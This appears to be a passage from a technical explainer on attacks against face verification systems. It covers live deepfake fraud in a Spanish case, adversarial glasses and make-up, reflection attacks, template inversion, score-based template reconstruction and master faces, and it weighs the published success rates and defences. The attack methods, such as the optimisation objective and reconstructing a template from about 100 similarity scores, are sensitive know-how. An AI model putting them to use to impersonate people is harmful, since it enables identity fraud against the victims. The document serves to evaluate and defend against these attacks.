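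His ranking depends on what the check requires, though. A single authentic photograph is enough for a system that accepts one still image, but not for one that requires the user to turn their head or hold up an identity card. A public video might happen to contain some of the required movements. For a live conversation, the attacker needs something that can respond, usually a deepfake. Klare's slides include no data on how often attackers use each method.

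A deepfake that looks convincing may also fail to match the victim. Schuckers and her colleagues test face-swapping apps, and she showed one example that matched the target person in every frame. Another looked convincing at a glance but couldn't follow the subject's movements in real time, and none of its frames matched. She said her laboratory had started this work after finding that most of the face swaps in the benchmark datasets used to train detection systems didn't match the person they were supposed to imitate.

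The history of these datasets makes this plausible. Most of the video datasets that researchers use to evaluate face swapping were built for detecting forgeries, according to the survey *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026). A fake video can serve that purpose without being able to fool a matcher. *De-Fake* (2025) similarly criticises existing datasets for covering only whether an image is real or fake, and not whether the swap preserves the victim's identity.

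Other face swaps match very well. *FaceSwapGuard* (2025) submitted 1,000 swapped images, made with two published methods, to several commercial face verification services. More than 90% matched the source face on every service. The paper calls this share a false match rate, but it is an attack success rate. The test was fairly easy for the attacker because the services compared each swap with the same photograph that had supplied the face. A bank would normally use a different photograph, such as the one on a passport, and some of these swaps might fail that comparison.

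These findings are compatible, because the quality of a swap depends on the method and on whether it has to work live. But if most swaps in a deepfake detector's test set don't match the victim, a matcher would reject them anyway, and the detector's score mostly reflects attacks that pose no threat to the system. The swaps that do match may be better made and harder to detect. A useful test would discard every swap the matcher rejects, then measure how many of the rest the detector catches.

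### The Murcia case

In August 2026, Spanish police announced the arrest of a man in Murcia whom they accuse of using live face swaps to obtain digital signature certificates in other people's names. The company that issues the certificates checked applicants by video. According to Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA*, he appeared on camera himself, holding a forged identity card, while software changed his face on screen to match the card's photograph. He also used lighting to imitate the card's security features. Police count 38 attempts using the identities of more than 30 real people.

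During one call the software lagged, and for about a second the company's staff saw the attacker's own face instead of the victim's. The company had also noticed and reported a series of suspicious applications, and police traced the attacker's communications and payments. They linked more than 320 phone lines to 24 devices. Most of the lines were registered under stolen identities.

The success rate of the 38 attempts is unknown because, according to Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026), the police haven't said how many succeeded. The case does show that someone thought the method worth trying dozens of times against a company whose business is verifying identities, and that a live video call with staff watching didn't immediately stop it.

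The case also shows that a matcher's accuracy may make little difference. The police account doesn't mention whether the company used automatic face matching. If it did, and compared the face on screen with the card, even a perfect matcher would have reported a match, because both pictures came from the attacker. Comparing the face with the photograph in an official record would have been a stronger check, unless the swap resembled the real citizen closely enough to match that too.

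Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* (2026) describes the attack as a camera injection and argues that injection detection could have protected the company. The police account doesn't use that term, but it fits, because the altered video must have replaced the camera's own picture. It is harder to say whether detection would have worked, because neither the software he used nor the company's existing checks are public. The only weakness the police described, a processing delay, is likely to become rarer as computers get faster.

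## How can an attacker's own appearance be altered to match another person?

The suspect in Murcia allegedly used software to replace his whole face. An attacker who can't tamper with the camera's data can still change what the camera sees, for example with patterned spectacles, a sticker or make-up. The attacker doesn't need to look like the victim, because a computer searches for a pattern that raises the similarity score. A person may see only the attacker in strange glasses.

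A pattern worn on the face to match another person is an adversarial example. It can work because a matcher accepts templates far from the victim's, so the pattern has to move the attacker's template only part of the way. But the pattern covers a small part of the face and has to work when captured by a real camera, and the attacker usually doesn't know the model.

### How does impersonation differ from avoiding recognition?

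Researchers make these patterns either for impersonation, where the aim is a false acceptance of the attacker as a particular other person, or for dodging, where the aim is only to avoid being recognised. Dodging causes a false rejection, which may help someone avoid a watchlist but doesn't let them into anybody else's account.

Dodging, or avoiding a match with one's own record, is much easier than impersonation. Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and a new picture of the attacker normally scores 0.75 against their own record. Almost any large enough change to the attacker's template will bring that score below 0.40, and covering part of the face helps. To impersonate a typical stranger, the attacker has to raise a score from about 0 to 0.40, and only changes that move their template towards that stranger's will do it.

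In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues used randomly coloured glasses to try to stop a commercial service from recognising faces. This worked immediately on several pictures, so they concentrated on impersonation, which required a search. A high success rate at avoiding recognition is therefore weak evidence that the same method could make a system mistake an attacker for someone else.

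### What does the attacker optimise?

For verification, the attacker looks for the pattern r that maximises:

average over x and t of cos(f(t(x ⊕ r)), v) − α × roughness(r) − β × unprintability(r)

Here x is a photograph of the attacker, and x ⊕ r is the same photograph with the pattern r placed on a permitted area, such as the frames of a pair of glasses. The function t makes a random change that might occur in front of a camera, such as a small turn of the head or dimmer light. The recognition model f computes a template from the result, and the cosine measures how similar that template is to the victim's template v.

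The other two terms help the pattern still work once it is printed and photographed. Roughness is usually the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A camera blurs fine detail, so a pattern that depends on sharp contrasts between neighbours may lose its effect. Unprintability is high if the pattern contains colours that a printer can't reproduce. The weights α and β determine how much similarity the attacker gives up for a smoother or more printable pattern.

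Attackers average a pattern's score over several poses because nobody stands in the same position twice. Suppose one pattern scores 0.70 when the attacker looks straight ahead but 0.10 in four other poses, while a second scores 0.45 in all five. An attacker who optimised for the first pose alone would choose the first pattern, but its average is only 0.22. At a threshold of 0.40, it works in one pose, while the second pattern works in all five. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) describes this averaging, called expectation over transformation, as the standard way to make physical attacks.

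Measurements by Sharif and colleagues show why an attack that works digitally may fail in front of a camera. When they could alter every pixel of the face, they succeeded every time with an average change of 1.7 colour levels, probably too small to see. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, more than 13 times as much. So they switched to a visible pattern on glasses, where they could make much larger changes.

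The formula can vary with the system. Sharif and colleagues attacked networks that choose a name from a list, so they maximised the probability of the victim's name instead of a cosine. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (Claudel, Guo and Xing, 2026) uses the cosine and adds a term that pushes the template away from the attacker's own.

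That extra term is useful against a system that looks for the closest person on file. Verification compares the picture only with the person the attacker claims to be, so the picture can still resemble the attacker. In the tests by Claudel and colleagues on the FaceNet model, a patch raised the average similarity to the victim from 0.18 to 0.48. The patched pictures still had an average similarity of 0.69 to the attacker.

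### What else can carry the pattern?

The same principle applies to other ways of changing a face. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) describes early work with stickers on the forehead, infrared lights on a cap and patterns projected onto the skin. Infrared helps the attacker because people can't see it, although some cameras can detect it. Projected light needs no printing, but Borsukiewicz and colleagues note that it requires a projector and controlled lighting.

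An attacker can use make-up to imitate the victim's features directly, or have a computer choose the make-up by optimisation. According to *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026), high-quality make-up has led to successful impersonation. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe an optimised method from 2023 that needs photographs of the attacker and the victim, and a new search for each attacker. Make-up also fits a face better than a flat sticker because it bends with the skin.

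Other researchers have used printed three-dimensional surfaces. One method in the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) adjusts a small set of numbers that describe the shape and texture of a face, rather than every point of the surface separately. This makes the search faster and helps the result work on unfamiliar models.

### What did the 2016 spectacles show?

Three of the researchers wore the printed glasses made by Sharif and colleagues. Each tried to be identified as one randomly chosen person by a neural network trained to recognize ten people, and as another by a network trained to recognize 143. They had white-box access to both networks. Each wearer stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows, and moved their head slightly.

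| Network | Wearer | Target | Success, most probable name | Success, with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Man, 41 | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | Woman, 24 | A male colleague | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | Man, 24 | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | Man, 41 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Woman, 24 | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | Man, 24 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

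Each row gives shares of pictures for one wearer and one target. The results vary too much for three wearers to establish a typical success rate, but they show that a pair of glasses can sometimes make a network confuse people of different sexes and ages.

The networks were classifiers with a fixed list of names, not verification systems. Without a threshold, such a network always outputs a name from the list, so the attacker only has to make the victim more probable than everyone else on it. Because the probabilities must add up to one, a face that doesn't closely resemble anyone on the list can still get a high probability for one name if it resembles the others even less. A verification system has no such list and requires a minimum similarity to the victim.

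The test in the last column is closer to verification, because the victim's probability also had to reach a threshold. At the ten-person network's threshold, no ordinary impostors were falsely accepted, but a test with so few people can't establish a rate near one in a million. For the 143-person network, the false acceptance rate was 0.4%, which is 4,000 times one in a million. These results aren't evidence of what would happen at the false match rates (FMRs) NIST uses.

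In one respect, the test was harder than a real attack by an outsider. Both networks had been trained to recognize the wearers, so the victim's name had to score higher than the wearer's own.

Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service, without knowing its model. They trained it on the same ten people, and for each picture it returned the three most probable names with scores. All four impersonations they tried succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. They added these glasses to the pictures digitally and did not try wearing them.

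*Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* reports that with later spectacles, an average of 67.58% of video frames were classified as the target. It gives no FMR for this result.

### Why does a pattern made for one model often work less well on another?

A pattern transfers if it also works on a model other than the one used to make it. Patterns can transfer because models trained to recognise faces tend to learn some of the same features. But a pattern may also exploit peculiarities of the model used to make it, and that part of its effect disappears on another model.

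A simplified calculation shows how quickly the effect can shrink. Suppose both models respond linearly and are equally sensitive to every colour value, but they agree on only a share q of the values about whether an increase raises or lowers the score. Then:

gain on the target model = (2q − 1) × gain on the attacker's model

If the models agree on 60% of the values, only 20% of the gain carries over to the target model. A pattern that raises the score by 0.50 on the attacker's model raises it by 0.10 on the target, far too little to cross a threshold of 0.40. Dodging is less sensitive to this loss because a template can stop matching its owner by moving in any of many directions.

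Attackers can improve transfer by optimising on several models at once, which favours patterns that affect them all. Transfer also depends on the search method. *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (2021) tested impersonation images made on one model, ArcFace, against other models, and its method succeeded nearly twice as often as an earlier one. However, *Face De-Identification* describes transfer to unknown commercial systems, without any queries to them, as a central challenge.

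Borsukiewicz and colleagues measured how well dodging with simulated face paint transfers between models. One set of chevrons, optimised on a version of FaceNet, reduced that model's accuracy to 0.6%, but three other models kept accuracies between 36% and 58%. Chevrons optimised on one of those three reduced its accuracy only to 64%, but reduced FaceNet's to 15%. Success on a new model therefore depends partly on how fragile that model is, so testing only a fragile model will overestimate transfer.

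### How successful are recent attacks?

Five recent experiments used different methods. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, built a grey forehead patch by repeatedly trying soft blobs and keeping whichever one reduced recognition most. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, displayed a pattern on a phone held near the mouth. Claudel and colleagues pasted patches into stored pictures, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues painted volunteers' faces. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, used a sheet of glass to reflect the victim's face over the attacker's.

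| Study | Aim | Attacker's access | People and models | FMR | Digital success | Physical success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaznacheev and colleagues | Dodging | Scores from ArcFace, none from FaceNet | 10 people in the physical test, 2 models | **Not given** | ArcFace 69–81%, FaceNet 86–87% | ArcFace 63–72%, FaceNet 92–99% |
| Borsukiewicz and colleagues | Dodging | White-box to the models used for optimisation, transfer to the rest | 20 people in the physical test, 10 models | **Not given** | 74% on average (best pattern, simulated paint) | 20% on average (same pattern) |
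| Leonenkova and colleagues | Dodging | No access to the target, transfer from 3 models | 5 people, 1 commercial camera | **Not given** | Similarity scores only | 48–56% |
| Claudel and colleagues | Impersonation | Not stated for this test | Stored celebrity pictures, FaceNet | **Not given** | 26.7% | Not tested |
| Fitzsimmons and Czajka | Impersonation | No access needed | 100 faces shown on a screen, 5 models | 1% | Not tested | 0–7.3% accepted as the target |
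| Fitzsimmons and Czajka | Impersonation | No access needed | The same | 5% | Not tested | 0.5–9.3% accepted as the target |

Only Fitzsimmons and Czajka give an FMR, so the other success rates are not fairly comparable with theirs or with each other. For the open model discussed earlier, the threshold is 0.19 at an FMR of one in 1,000 and an estimated 0.36 at one in a million. A patch that raised every attacker's score to 0.30 would have a success rate of 100% at the first threshold and 0% at the second.

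A stricter threshold, however, makes dodging easier. Several of the volunteers painted by Borsukiewicz and colleagues said they could no longer unlock their own phones with Face ID. The researchers suggest this is because phones use an especially strict threshold.

The 26.7% from Claudel and colleagues is the only success rate for optimised impersonation in the table. They also report 54% against another model, ResNet50, but that model separated people poorly, giving different people an average similarity of 0.66 to 0.68 even without a patch. Their comparison table lists 9.1% for adversarial glasses and 4.7% for a sticker on a hat, although they write that their method is no better than existing ones. The 2016 glasses had reached 100% for some pairs, so success rates evidently depend heavily on the choice of test.

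Some attacks were much less effective in physical tests than in digital ones. In the study by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, the best face paint lowered average accuracy to 26% on simulated pictures but only to 80% on real faces. Accuracy on real faces was 95% with random paint, so optimising the paint made a difference, but most comparisons still succeeded. Accuracy varied widely between models, from 49% for one version of FaceNet to 97% for a small modern network.

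Kaznacheev and colleagues' patch worked better on FaceNet than on ArcFace, the model used to make it, but their control tests suggest this was mostly because FaceNet fails when something covers the forehead, rather than because the attack transferred well. On one digital test set, covering the forehead with a piece of somebody else's forehead defeated FaceNet 68% of the time and ArcFace only 6%. The optimised patch raised these rates by 75 percentage points on ArcFace but only 18 on FaceNet.

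Leonenkova and colleagues provide better evidence of transfer to a commercial product. Their five volunteers made 125 attempts with each method, and the camera failed to recognise them in about half of the attempts with the new patches, compared with about a quarter for three earlier methods. A black screen, a white screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition. The researchers expected a phone screen to make the smoothness penalty unnecessary, but the smoother patches did slightly better (56% against 48%). The camera's maker may offer defences that they didn't test.

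### Can a reflection defeat matching and detection together?

Pepper's ghost is a stage illusion from the 19th century. A sheet of glass reflects a hidden, brightly lit figure towards the audience, who see it floating among the actors behind the glass. In the attack, the glass stands between the attacker and the camera and reflects a picture of the victim. If a share R of the light is reflected, the camera records approximately:

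(1 − R) × attacker's face + R × victim's picture

A photo of an attacker made to look like another person resembles a morph, a blend of two faces, except that the blending happens before the photo is taken. It isn't an adversarial example in the strict sense, because nobody optimises the image.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka claim that the attack defeats matching, presentation attack detection (PAD) and morph detection at the same time, with up to 32.75% of frames accepted. That figure comes from ArcFace at an FMR of 5%, and most of those frames matched a third person instead of the victim:

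| Matcher | As the target, FMR 1% | As a third person, FMR 1% | As the target, FMR 5% | As a third person, FMR 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0% | 0.04% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| AdaFace | 5.5% | 0% | 8.4% | 0% |
| buffalo_l | 7.3% | 0% | 9.3% | 0% |
| VGG-Face | 2.8% | 0.4% | 6.1% | 20.4% |
| ArcFace | 0% | 13.5% | 6.7% | 25.3% |

In verification, a match with anyone other than the target is useless to the attacker. Some of these matches also happen by chance when a picture is compared with 98 other people at a false match rate (FMR) of 1% or 5%.

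The share accepted as the target is more informative, but an ordinary stranger would also sometimes be accepted, at a rate equal to the FMR. At an FMR of 5%, the highest result was 9.3%, less than twice the stranger's rate. At 1%, buffalo_l accepted frames at seven times the stranger's rate, while ArcFace and MagFace accepted none. The frames included both weak and strong reflections, so an attacker who used only the most effective strength might do better. An FMR of 1% is still 10,000 times as high as one in a million, and the experiment doesn't show whether the attack would work at that stricter setting.

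The PAD results are weaker evidence than they appear. The three detectors passed between 80% and 96% of frames with strong reflections, but the "attacker" was a photograph on a laptop screen, because the researchers chose not to use living subjects. PAD should catch a face on a screen, yet the detectors passed 90% to 95% of the frames without any reflection. The researchers had trained two of the three on datasets that included screen attacks.

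The detectors had therefore failed before the ghost appeared, and two of them flagged slightly more frames once it did. Fitzsimmons and Czajka believe that living subjects would not change their conclusions. That may be true of matching, but these PAD results can't show how a detector would respond to a reflection over a live face.

Morph detectors look for signs that a picture blends two people. Four detectors missed between 16% and 61% of the ghost frames when set to reject 3% of genuine pictures. Two of the same detectors missed no ordinary digital morphs, and one missed all of them.

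The published results cover each stage separately. A frame must pass every stage to succeed, so the combined success rate over all frames can't exceed the share of frames accepted as the target, which is 7.3% for buffalo_l at an FMR of 1%.

### Which defences work against an attacker who knows about them?

A defence that stops existing patterns may still fail against one designed to evade it. An attacker who can query or copy a detector can subtract its alarm score from the objective and search for a pattern that matches the victim and gets a low alarm score. A convincing test therefore lets the attacker adapt to the defence, and none of the five recent experiments does this. Only Fitzsimmons and Czajka measured separate detectors, and they did not tune the reflections to evade them.

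Adversarial training adds altered pictures, labelled with the correct identities, to the training data so that the model learns to ignore the alterations. Sharif and colleagues report that an early version only slightly increased the amount of change an attacker needed to make. They judged that the other defences available in 2016 either were ineffective or had been tested only on simple tasks or weaker networks. Training on patterned glasses should help against similar glasses, but it is not guaranteed to help against make-up or a patch elsewhere on the face.

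Input filtering blurs, compresses or otherwise simplifies a picture before matching, to try to remove the pattern. It is better suited to faint digital changes than to physical patterns, which must already work when captured by a camera. An attacker who knows the filter can include it among the random changes t in the objective. Claudel and colleagues included blur for a different reason, to make their patches more robust.

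A model ensemble requires several different matchers to agree, so a pattern has to transfer to all of them. In the ghost test, at an FMR of 1%, buffalo_l accepted 7.3% of frames as the target and ArcFace accepted none, so a system that required both would have accepted none. It would also have rejected no genuine pairs, because neither model rejected any. But nobody had designed the reflections to beat both models. An attacker who expects an ensemble can optimise on several models together, as Leonenkova and colleagues did for dodging.

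Presentation attack detection (PAD) may recognise a printed patch or a screen. Spectacles and make-up are harder to detect because most of the picture still shows a live face. According to Borsukiewicz and colleagues, the printed three-dimensional surfaces can evade both matchers and anti-spoofing software. Claudel and colleagues found that their patches attracted nearly all of the model's attention, and suggest that a system might flag pictures in which one small area dominates the result. They did not build or test such a detector.

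A simpler defence is to have an attendant ask people to remove their glasses and hats. This defeats patterns on those objects, even if the attacker expects the request, but not patterns in make-up. A system can also require a match in several frames, because one that lets someone in after a single match gives an attacker many chances in a few seconds. At an FMR of 1%, buffalo_l accepted only 7.3% of the ghost frames, but 27 of the 100 videos contained at least one accepted frame.

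## Can a matching face be built without a photograph of the victim?

Most of the attacks described so far start from a picture of the victim, but an attacker without one can sometimes build a matching face from information that the recognition system leaks. A stolen template is the most useful, because the matcher compares templates. Similarity scores are less useful, but a hundred of them can be enough. An attacker who learns only "accept" or "reject" has to rely on good guesses.

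### What can an attacker do with a stolen template?

Template inversion turns the 512 or so numbers in a stolen template back into a face, though the numbers mean nothing to a person reading them. The attacker trains a neural network on many pairs of photographs and their templates to produce a picture from a template alone. The system accepts the picture if its template is close enough to the stolen one, even if the picture is a poor likeness of the victim.

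*LBFTI* (2026), which describes a recent inversion method, makes the typical assumptions that the attacker gets the victim's template from a leaked database, from an insider or by intercepting it in transit, and doesn't know the model's internals. According to *SlerpFace* (2024), attackers can collect training pairs by submitting their own pictures to the system and recording the templates. This takes more access than the leak alone provides.

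With that access, inversion works well at lenient thresholds. Kim and colleagues compare published results on Labeled Faces in the Wild, the public photograph collection. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the method from *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017) succeeds 95.2% of the time, and the other methods listed succeed 94% to 98% of the time. At the stricter rate of one in 10,000, they list only one result, 73%, for a different method.

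The 2017 paper also distinguishes between matching the photograph that produced the stolen template and matching another photograph of the same person. The second case matters after a leak, because a company might delete its old records and ask customers for new pictures. Suppose the old template has a similarity of 0.90 to the built face and 0.75 to the customer's new photograph. If the ways these two differ from the template are unrelated, their similarity to each other is about 0.90 × 0.75, or 0.68. That is far above a threshold of 0.40, so new photographs may not stop the built face from matching.

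*LBFTI* also gives the attacker the goal of matching on a model that was not used to train the inversion network. An attacker who succeeds could use a template leaked from one company to attack an account at another.

Template protection makes a leak less useful by storing a transformed version of the template. *SlerpFace* rotates templates across the sphere towards random noise. Image generators produce less consistent faces from noisy templates, but the matcher can still compare them because all templates rotate in the same direction. Template protection doesn't stop an attacker who receives similarity scores, because a useful matcher has to produce meaningful scores from protected templates too.

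### How can similarity scores reveal a template?

Kim and colleagues' attack needs no stolen template. It works because a similarity score is a simple sum. If x is the template of a picture the attacker submits and y is the victim's hidden template, both of length one, then:

s = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x₅₁₂y₅₁₂

The attacker can estimate x by running the picture through their own recognition model. Each score then gives one linear equation in the 512 unknown numbers of y.

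For example, if the hidden template is (0.48, 0.60, 0.64), a picture with the template (1, 0, 0) scores 0.48 and one with the template (0, 1, 0) scores 0.60. The attacker now knows two of the three numbers. Using zero for the third and scaling the result to length one gives a guess with a similarity of 0.77 to the hidden template.

The same method works with more numbers. If the attacker submits Q pictures whose templates are all at right angles to each other, the estimate and its similarity to the hidden template are:

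estimate = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s_Q x_Q

similarity = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_Q²)

If templates were spread evenly over the sphere, an estimate made from 100 scores would typically have a similarity of √(100/512), or 0.44, to the victim's template. That would pass a threshold of 0.40, even though 100 equations are far too few to solve for 512 unknowns. The attacker then uses an inversion network to turn the estimated template into a face.

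The attacker can use a different model from the one in the target system. Well-trained models tend to arrange faces in similar ways, so two pictures that are close together in one model are usually close together in another. The attacker can therefore treat the target system's scores as if they came from the attacker's own model, with some error.

### Where does the estimate lose accuracy?

Kim and colleagues identify three sources of error:

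- **Model mismatch:** the target's scores differ from those the attacker's model would give.
- **Missing directions:** 100 scores describe only part of a 512-number template.
- **Face building:** the finished picture's template differs from the estimate.

They measured these errors in an earlier version of the attack, published in 2024 by a group that included one of them. Four experiments removed or reduced the errors step by step:

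| Experiment | Remaining errors | Mean similarity to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attacker uses a different model from the target | all three | 0.33 |
| 2. Attacker uses the target's own model | missing directions, face building | 0.46 |
| 3. Same, with perfect face building | missing directions | 0.53 |
| 4. Same, with the best 100 directions | missing directions, reduced as far as possible | 0.64 |

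A false match rate (FMR) of one in a million required an estimated similarity of a little over 0.5. About 0.2% of the faces reached that threshold in the first experiment, but more than 97% of the estimates did in the fourth.

The losses roughly multiply. The older inversion network's faces had a similarity of about 0.88 to the intended template. Multiplying this by 0.53, the result with perfect face building, gives 0.47, close to the 0.46 in the second experiment. An attack with several moderate errors can therefore do well at a lenient threshold and fail almost completely at a strict one.

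The fourth experiment succeeds because real templates vary much more in some directions than in others, and a standard method called principal component analysis finds those directions. A similarity of 0.64 means that the chosen directions account for about 41% of the template's squared length (0.64²), compared with 28% for the directions in the earlier attack and 20% if templates varied equally in all directions.

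The 2026 attack reduces each error without using more scores against the victim's record. It uses these better directions and a new inversion network, which raises the similarity between the intended template and the finished face from 0.88 to 0.98. It also uses the target's scores from comparing the query pictures with each other to reduce the mismatch between models.

### How often did the score-based attack succeed?

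Kim and colleagues tested the attack on Amazon Rekognition, Amazon's commercial matching service, which returns a confidence score from 0 to 100. They enrolled 3,000 photographs from LFW as victims and used 100 scores against each. They then checked whether the face they had built reached a confidence of 99, the threshold Amazon recommends for law enforcement:

| Version of the attack | Success at confidence 99 |
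|---|---|
| 2024 attack, repeated on the current service | 0.33% |
| With the correction for model mismatch | 2.83% |
| With the better directions | 46.68% |
| With both | 56.10% |
| With both and the new inversion network | 92.80% |

Success was slightly higher on two other collections, at 95.24% and 96.87%. The choice of directions made the largest difference, but the number of scores also mattered. Nearly every attempt succeeded with 60 scores at thresholds of 80 and 90, but at a threshold of 99 the success rate stayed low until about 50 scores and then rose sharply.

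At an estimated FMR of one in a million, the attack succeeded 32.63% to 89.27% of the time against three open models that the attacker did not have. The success rate was lowest against the model that differed from the attacker's in design, training data and training objective. The rates against the other two were higher than the 76.83% achieved against the attacker's own model. Kim and colleagues suggest that templates from those two models lie closer to the 100 chosen directions, which more than makes up for the mismatch with the attacker's model.

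The open-model results depend on thresholds estimated from only a few of the highest scores. For the model with the lowest attack success rate, the estimated threshold at a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million is 0.52, but the trend at higher FMRs suggests about 0.36. The attack succeeded 99.63% of the time at 0.30, the threshold for one in 100,000. If the correct threshold for one in a million is nearer 0.36, the reported success rate of 32.63% is probably much too low.

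The higher threshold would also be impractical for many uses. On AgeDB, a collection with large age differences between photographs, the same model at a threshold of 0.52 accepted only 32% of genuine pairs but 50% of the attack faces. The attacker has an advantage here because they build the face from scores against the enrolled photograph itself, while the real person has to match that photograph with one that may have been taken years later.

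The 100 scores include only comparisons with the victim's record. The correction for model mismatch also uses 4,950 scores from comparing the attacker's own query pictures with each other, but these don't involve the victim and the attacker can reuse them. Kim and colleagues submitted the faces as image files of only 128 by 128 pixels. The faces barely resembled the victims, so an attendant would probably notice the difference. A generator that produced larger faces (512 by 512 pixels) succeeded 53.92% of the time at confidence 99.

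### Which defences work against score-based attacks?

The first defence is to withhold the scores, which removes the equations for everyone except insiders. Rounding the scores instead is weaker than it sounds. Kim and colleagues did not test it, but a rough calculation shows why. If 100 scores give an estimate with a similarity of 0.64, a typical score is about 0.064. Rounding cosine scores to the nearest 0.1 adds an error of about 0.029 to each, which seems large by comparison. But the errors point in unrelated directions, so they mainly add length to the estimate:

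0.64² ÷ √(0.64² + 100 × 0.029²) ≈ 0.58

Rounding lowers the similarity only from 0.64 to 0.58. It may work better on a commercial confidence score. Kim and colleagues model Amazon's score as an S-shaped function of the cosine similarity. The curve is nearly flat for unrelated faces, so rounding to whole numbers could hide many of the small differences that the attack uses.

Limits on attempts are more reliable. Against Amazon at confidence 99, the attack needed more than about 50 scores, so locking a record after five failures would stop it early. The limit has to apply to the victim's record and last long enough. If it resets every day, an attacker can collect 50 scores in ten days.

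Query-pattern detection looks for suspicious series of pictures. Earlier score-based attacks used between 4,000 and 300,000 queries, and most adjusted each picture according to the previous answers. This produces a series of similar pictures that a service can detect. The 2026 attack uses pictures chosen in advance, so it produces no such series. But comparing 100 different faces with one person's record is also unusual, and a service could flag that with a simple count.

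An operator could also use a model whose templates are harder to estimate. The attack succeeded 41.33% of the time against a model designed to spread templates more evenly, compared with 89.27% and 84.93% against two models of the same design without this feature. Against another model, which arranges faces differently from common open models, it succeeded 0.13% of the time. The attacker used the same substitute model throughout, so it is unclear how well either defence would work against someone whose substitute was closer to the operator's model.

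### What can an attacker do with only "accept" and "reject"?

An attacker who learns almost nothing from each "reject" can still try faces that match unusually many people, whether natural ones or computer-generated master faces. With several attempts, the attacker wants a set of faces that together match as many people as possible. If M people are enrolled and the attacker may try Q faces, the aim is to maximise:

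coverage = number of people matched by at least one of the Q faces ÷ M

Choosing the Q faces that together match the most people is a version of the maximum coverage problem. The Q faces that individually match the most people may not be the best set, because their matches may overlap. Suppose face A matches ten people, face B matches nine, eight of whom also match A, and face C matches five others. A and B together cover 11 people, while A and C cover 15.

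Finding the best possible set of faces is impractical for a large collection. A greedy method picks the face that covers the most people, removes those people, and repeats. When it chooses from a fixed list of candidates, it always covers at least 63% as many people as the best possible set of the same size.

### Did the first master faces match as many people as claimed?

*Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf, 2021) describes an evolutionary search that repeatedly varies the input to a face generator and keeps the faces that match the most people. Nine faces together matched 44% of the 5,749 people in LFW on each of two models, FaceNet and SphereFace, at a false match rate of about one in 1,000. Nine random faces would be expected to match about 0.9%. On a third model, Dlib, nine master faces matched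 64% at the software's recommended threshold.

The search for these nine faces used the same people as the test. In a fairer experiment, Shmelkin and colleagues searched with 4,038 people and tested on the other 1,711. A single master face still matched 17% to 22% of the new people, so the result did not come only from reusing the same people. But the search and the test used the same recognition model, which a real attacker may not have.

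Many of the master faces looked like older people. Shmelkin and colleagues suggest that older white men were common in LFW and less varied than younger ones, so one face could match many of them. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021) similarly proposes that master faces come from dense areas of the template space. In its simulated presentation attacks, master faces generally still produced false matches.

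Templates that cover many people are much easier to find than faces that do. For Dlib, Shmelkin and colleagues found nine points in the template space that covered 92% of the people in LFW. When they turned these points into pictures, Dlib's detector recognised only two of the nine as faces, and the best picture covered about 2% of the people.

Other papers reported similar coverage. In *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023), 80 attack faces covered more than 90% of the people in LFW, but an attacker could need all 80 attempts, which is more than many systems allow. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) extended the method to three-dimensional recognition but left better transfer between models to future work.

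In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) tested the master faces published by Nguyen's and Shmelkin's groups on six newer models, from 2019 to 2021, using three photograph collections. At an FMR of one in 1,000, a master face matched on average only 0.01% to 0.31% of the people, and its scores were much like those of ordinary strangers.

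The faces did no better on LFW, matching at most 0.07% of the people, even though both groups had used large parts of the dataset in their searches. This suggests that the earlier success depended mainly on optimising for a particular recognition model, not on having seen the victims' photographs.

When matches were counted by photograph instead of by person, the highest match rates were two to four times the FMR, the rate expected by chance. These came from a collection with many young faces. False match rates tend to be higher among the very young, so ordinary faces might have matched as often.

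Terhörst and colleagues also argue that better models will make master faces even less effective. They imagine a perfect model in which no two people match each other. One master face could then match at most 12.5% of the possible people in their two-dimensional example and 7.5% in three dimensions. The share becomes tiny in the 128 or 512 dimensions that real models use.

The weakness of this argument is that it assumes perfect separation. Real people's templates form clusters, and master faces exploit those clusters. The calculation for high dimensions also extrapolates from curves fitted to between three and ten dimensions, and Terhörst and colleagues recommend it only as a guide to the order of magnitude.

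### Can master faces beat chance on modern systems?

Paik and colleagues found that an attacker can build a matching face without a photograph of the victim if the attacker has an account with the matching service behind the target system. The service's scores for pairs of the attacker's own pictures reveal how their hidden templates are arranged relative to each other, much as a table of distances between cities is enough to draw a map. If the columns of a matrix A are the hidden templates, the table of scores is S = AᵀA. The attacker can find another matrix L with LᵀL = S. Then L = RA, where R is an unknown rotation or reflection.

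The attacker's map may therefore be a rotated or mirrored version of the service's template space, but the same faces lie close together in both. So a set of points that covers the most people on the map also covers the most people in the template space. The attacker chooses these points with a greedy method, then uses scores to build faces for them, much as in the score-based attack but without any scores against the victim's record.

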